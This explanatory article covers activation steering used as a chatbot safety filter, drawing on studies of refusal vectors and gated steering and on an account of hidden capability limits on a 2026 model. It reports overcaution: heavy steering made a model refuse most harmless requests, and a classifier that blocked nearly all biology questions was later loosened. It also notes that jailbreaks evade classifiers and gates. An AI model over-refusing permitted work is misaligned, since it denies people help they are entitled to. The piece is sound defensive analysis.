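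The provider can use a classifier to check each request and set every steering strength to zero for the answer if the request looks suspicious. The user then gets an answer from the unsteered model instead of a refusal. If a nurse's question about overdoses triggers the check by mistake, the nurse still gets a normal answer in the default tone. Because false alarms do so little harm, the provider can make this check far more sensitive than one that blocks requests. However, the server has to reprocess the conversation without steering, jailbreaks that look harmless will still get past the classifier, and earlier steered answers remain in the conversation.

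Repeated attempts are also a useful sign of misuse, because few people have an innocent reason to send the same refused request under a dozen settings. The provider should therefore count refusals across all of an account's settings and freeze the controls at zero after several. Some of these users will be curious or doing research, so a warning and a way to apply for access make more sense than an immediate ban. Someone with many accounts can evade the count, and keeping it requires the provider to retain records of sensitive requests, which reduces users' privacy.

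These defenses are a backup for presets and narrow sliders, whose settings the provider has already tested. They are almost the only protection when users supply their own vectors, so a provider should offer that option only to people it has vetted, or only on models whose weights anyone can already download.

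## Using steering as a safety filter

Adding a vector that points toward refusal makes a model turn down more requests, so a provider could also offer steering as a way to make a chatbot more cautious. Often someone other than the user would set it, such as a parent for a child, a school for its pupils, or a business for its customers. The filter also has to let the model answer ordinary questions, and early attempts did this badly.

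### Always-on and conditional steering

Always-on steering adds the refusal vector on every request. In the simple account of refusal given earlier, this raises the reading for each one, so the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous as well as disguised harmful ones.

Conditional steering first checks whether the request looks harmful, for example, and adds the vector only if it does. Both kinds of steering fit one formula:

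$$h \leftarrow h + g(h)\,\alpha v$$

Here *v* is the refusal vector, α is its strength, and *g* is a gate that is always 1 in always-on steering but depends on the request or the model's activations in conditional steering. A conditional filter can stop only the harmful requests that its gate detects. A gate that relies on activations may miss jailbroken requests, whose activations Goyal and Daumé found to be close to those of harmless requests.

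### The cost of leaving refusal turned up

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) measured how an always-on filter affects Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They asked the model for a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, which it refused, and listed the 52 autoencoder features that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They turned up each feature in turn on 250 test requests and chose the one that raised refusals of harmful requests the most. For the main tests, they held its activation at 10 or 12.

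| Setup | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Dangerous-sounding but harmless requests refused | Exam accuracy (MMLU) | Math accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 58% | 6% | 22% | 69% | 83% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 70% | 18% | 55% | 68% | 84% |
| Feature held at 10 | 91% | 41% | 36% | 59% | 70% |
| Feature held at 12 | 96% | 68% | 46% | 36% | 36% |
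| Held at 12, only when a classifier flags the request | 86% | 9% | 22% | 66% | 85% |

At a steering strength of 12, the model refused nearly every harmful request, many of them disguised, but it also refused two thirds of the harmless ones. It answered the exam questions but got them wrong, often by choosing option C. Turning up a feature for Western philosophy sometimes reduced accuracy even more, and made the model name Alan Turing as the creator of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from steering hard with a single feature rather than from making the model cautious.

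Milder always-on steering worked well against jailbreaks that append a string of computer-optimized text to the request. Holding two refusal features at 5 cut the success rate of these attacks from 54% to 8%, with a loss of under 5 points on the exam and none in math. Steering was less effective against an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. Holding one feature at 6 reduced that attack's success rate only from 91% to 82%, and reducing it to 10% required a setting of 12.

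O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make steering conditional without adding a separate gate. They multiplied the feature's existing activity instead of holding it at a fixed value, so that steering would act mainly when the model was already likely to refuse. Multiplying by 250 lowered exam accuracy to 44% and didn't increase refusals of harmful requests.

Using a separate classifier as the gate worked much better (last row of the table). The model's exam and math scores stayed close to those without the filter because most questions never triggered the steering. The filter missed more harm than always-on steering did because some harmful requests got past the classifier. The makers of the test set also built the classifier, so it may do worse on requests from real users.

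### IBM's condition vector

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, put the gate inside the model. Their method, from IBM, needs two vectors:

1. The refusal vector comes from 100 ordinary instructions, each paired with typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry, I can't") and of a helpful answer.
2. The condition vector comes from 4,050 machine-written harmful requests in 45 categories, contrasted with harmless ones.
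3. A search over the layers finds the one where the condition vector best separates the two groups, and the threshold that separates them.
4. When the model processes a new request, the software measures how closely the activations line up with the condition vector. If the result is on the harmful side of the threshold, *g* becomes 1 and the refusal vector applies to the rest of the answer. Otherwise *g* stays at 0.

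The steering filter raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusals of harmful requests from 19% to 83%, while its refusals of harmless requests rose only from 1% to 2.4%. Two other models went from refusing about half of the harmful requests to refusing between 86% and 91%. These are large gains, but Llama 2 13B refused 88% of the same requests without steering, so the filter mostly brought weakly protected models up to the level of well-protected ones. A commercial chatbot has less to gain. The harmless requests were also easy, such as naming two countries that use the euro, so the low false refusal rates don't show how the filter treats borderline questions.

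The conditions can also be topics, which is more useful for a school or business. Lee and colleagues made separate condition vectors for hate speech, sexual content, legal opinions, health advice and crime planning, and combined them into rules such as "refuse if the request is about hate speech or legal opinions". Reversing the comparison makes the model answer only health questions, for example, and refuse everything else. This also worked on topics that weren't in the training examples, including gambling and financial advice, and for most topics it worked better than telling the model what to answer.

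The filter worked best for topics that differ sharply from everything else. The paper's best case was hate speech. Confining a law firm's assistant to legal questions would be harder, because they resemble many other questions. Confining an assistant to schoolwork would probably be harder still, since schoolwork covers almost any subject.

### Apple's dynamically scaled steering

With an all-or-nothing gate, a request just past the threshold gets the full push and one just short of it gets none. In work first posted in December 2025, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replaced the switch with a gate that can take any value between 0 and 1 and changes from token to token. Apple's method works as follows:

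1. Collect three sets of 32 sentences: examples of the unwanted behavior, examples of the wanted behavior, and neutral sentences that the filter should leave alone.
2. Make a steering vector from the unwanted and wanted examples with any existing method, such as difference of means.
3. At each layer, average the activations over each sentence and train a small classifier to tell the unwanted sentences from the neutral ones.
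4. While the model runs, apply that classifier to every token and use its estimated probability as the gate.

The gate is

$$g(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where training sets *w* and *b*. If *w* · *h* + *b* is 3, the gate is 0.95, and with a strength of 4 the software adds 3.8*v*. If it is −3, the gate is 0.05 and the software adds only 0.2*v*. At 0, where the classifier can't tell, the token gets half the push.

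The researchers illustrate the gate's benefit by steering a model away from bananas. Always-on steering turned the opening of a fairy tale into computer code, although the story had nothing to do with bananas. With the gate, the model continued the story about an old man and his children.

They mainly tested the methods on toxic language rather than refusal. They tuned every method to produce as little toxic text as possible without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering exam accuracy by more than 3%. The table shows how much toxicity remained.

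| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Difference of means, always on | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| IBM's conditional method | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Difference of means with Apple's gate | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| LinEAS (steering trained across layers), always on | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| LinEAS with Apple's gate | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |

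The gate improved both steering methods on all three models. But on the largest model, IBM's method came close (11.1% against 9.8%) and kept slightly more exam accuracy. Results from three small models are also weak evidence about a commercial product.

When the small classifiers are poor, the method comes closer to steering everything, as ordinary steering does. A school might not notice that the gate had failed, because harmful answers would still be rare and the only visible change would be that the chatbot had become worse at homework. The neutral examples therefore matter a great deal. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues advise using a broad neutral set when the wanted behavior is narrow, as refusal is. For a school filter, that set should include the questions most likely to cause false alarms, such as those about sex education, wars and drug policy.

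Later work in 2026 refines how steering is applied once the gate opens. *GAPS* (2026) steers each entry of the activation vector only if that entry's current value is more typical of the unwanted behavior than of the wanted one. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers toward a constructive alternative instead of a flat refusal, which most parents and teachers would probably want. It also describes three other gated methods. AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength using one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, SafeSwitch turns on when a probe detects harm, and AlphaSteer learns a push that should be near zero on harmless requests. On all three models in Apple's tests, AlphaSteer left more toxicity than difference of means combined with Apple's gate.

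### Compared with classifiers and prompts

The rates that O'Brien and colleagues measured show how the choice would play out. Suppose a school's pupils send 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful:

| Filter | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42 | about 600 |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 31 | about 1,800 |
| Always-on steering, feature held at 12 | 4 | about 6,800 |
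| Steering after a classifier's flag | 14 | about 900 |

Their test requests were much trickier than ordinary schoolwork, so the real numbers should be lower, but always-on steering at that strength is plainly unusable. The instruction is a weaker filter than it looks in the other direction too, since it made the model refuse more than half of the harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. It did leave exam and math scores intact. (Its record against attacks spread over a whole conversation is unclear. The paper reports success rates of 29% and 71% for what appears to be the same instruction, and blames the difficulty of using a language model as the judge.)

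The table omits the option a provider would most need to compare, which is letting the classifier block requests without steering. Blocking would have stopped at least as many harmful requests, because a steered model can still answer requests the classifier flags. Steering after a classifier is useful only as a softer response, since the steered model may still answer a harmless request that the classifier flagged by mistake. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest steering for borderline requests, where the classifier has low confidence.

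An internal gate takes less compute than a separate classifier because it uses activations the model has already computed. On the 7-billion-parameter model, Apple's gate and steering together slowed text generation by 4% to 7%. The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used had 7 billion parameters, more than the model it protected. A classifier can be far smaller than a large commercial model, so the compute saved by using a gate matters less for those models.

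A commercial provider may also accept many false alarms from its classifiers. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that pass flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible. However, 20.9% of the runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, triggered a safety refusal and continued on the older model. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on this benchmark, compared with 88.0% without these safeguards.

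Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* that Anthropic at first blocked almost every biology question. In August, the company rewrote the classifier's rules and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. A provider can read and edit rules like these, but to correct an internal gate it has to change the examples, retrain, and test what the gate has learned. None of the steering studies compares an internal gate with a commercial classifier, so the case for replacing a classifier with a gate is weak. A provider that already runs a good classifier should keep it and test whether gated steering adds anything.

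### A setting for parents, schools and businesses

If a provider offers such a filter as a setting, the slider should control the gate's threshold rather than the steering strength. The threshold determines how many questions the filter affects, while increasing the strength mainly makes the affected answers worse. Lee and colleagues note that adjusting their threshold can make the filter stricter or looser, but they didn't test this as a control. The slider could have perhaps three positions. A provider would have to measure missed harm and false refusals at each one and show both figures to the parent or school choosing between them.

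The rule that a caution slider should only add caution matters here too, because the IBM method can also subtract the refusal vector for a chosen topic. A business with unrestricted access could turn off the model's refusals about crime as easily as it could limit the model to tax advice.

For many of these uses, a prompt is still the first thing to try. A shop that wants its chatbot to talk only about its products can say so in the system prompt, and current models follow instructions better than the ones IBM tested in 2024. Steering is more attractive for a school, because pupils have a reason to argue the chatbot out of its instructions. None of these studies tested a filter with parents, teachers or children.

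### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

The best-known case of a provider planning to limit its own model this way is Anthropic's Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026. Its system card described an additional restriction on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as help with building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes it. The safeguards would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would not hand the request to another model. Instead, the safeguards would limit Fable 5's effectiveness through methods "such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

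The revised card says only that the first version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which doesn't establish which of these methods Anthropic used. It adds that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of distress in the model, and that the launched version did not increase those signs.

Anthropic restricted such requests because it thought Fable 5 could speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the company expected the worst offenders to ignore that ban.

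Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, describes two separate complaints. One was about secrecy, because a user could ask for help, get a deliberately weakened answer and never find out. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the suspicion that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly.

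The other complaint was about the restriction itself, whether or not it was visible. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while denying it to others, which would increase the imbalance of power without stopping the frontier from advancing. Fortune (2026) reports that he proposed barring the leading lab from using its top model for such work while allowing everyone else to do so.

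The next day, Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped hiding it. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces most of the company's explanation. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly with "very few false positives". Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. It also warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so users should expect more false alarms while it improved the classifiers (quoted in The News International, *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible*, 2026).

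That argument has some merit. An attacker who sees a notice after every blocked attempt knows when a new wording has worked, and a hidden limit removes this feedback. But it also removes it for everyone else. A researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the question was unclear, the model made a mistake, or a filter weakened the result, so a limit on 0.03% of requests gives users reason to doubt the answers to many of the other 99.97%. A weakened answer can also do more harm than a refusal, because the user may base further work on it.

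Secrecy also makes errors harder to correct. Users can't report a false alarm they don't know about, so only Anthropic could judge how rare false alarms were. The visible biology blocks annoyed many more people, but those people complained, and two months later Anthropic had removed most of the blocks.

### What to tell people when someone else sets the dial

A notice about the filter has to appear in the chat itself. Disclosure in a 319-page document didn't satisfy Fable 5's users, and it would help a twelve-year-old using a school's chatbot even less. Before the first message, the school's notice could read, "Your school has made this chatbot more careful about drugs, gambling and adult content." When the filter changes an answer, a second notice could read, "A school setting limited this answer," with a link for reporting a mistake and the name of someone to ask instead.

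Anthropic's revised system is a reasonable example to follow for products that other businesses build on. In Anthropic's own apps, users see which model answered. Through the API, the request fails by default, and the response gives the developer a category for the refusal. Developers can opt in to an automatic fallback, which the response also records. Users still depend on the developer to tell them, so a provider could require developers who use the filter to show a visible notice.

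Users need to know who set the filter, which topics it covers and when it has acted. The provider can tell them this without publishing the vector, the threshold or the test requests. Publishing those would mostly help people trying to get around the filter.

Telling users when the filter has affected an answer is harder with steering than with blocking. IBM's gate is either open or shut, so the software can show a notice whenever it opens. Apple's gate is almost never exactly zero, so the notice would appear on nearly every answer and users would soon ignore it. The provider could set small gate values to zero and show the notice only when steering pushed some part of the answer strongly. It would have to choose the cutoff by comparing steered and unsteered answers, because even a small push at the first word can turn an answer into a refusal. If it can't find a cutoff that catches such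 cases, it should use a filter that blocks the request or visibly switches to another model.
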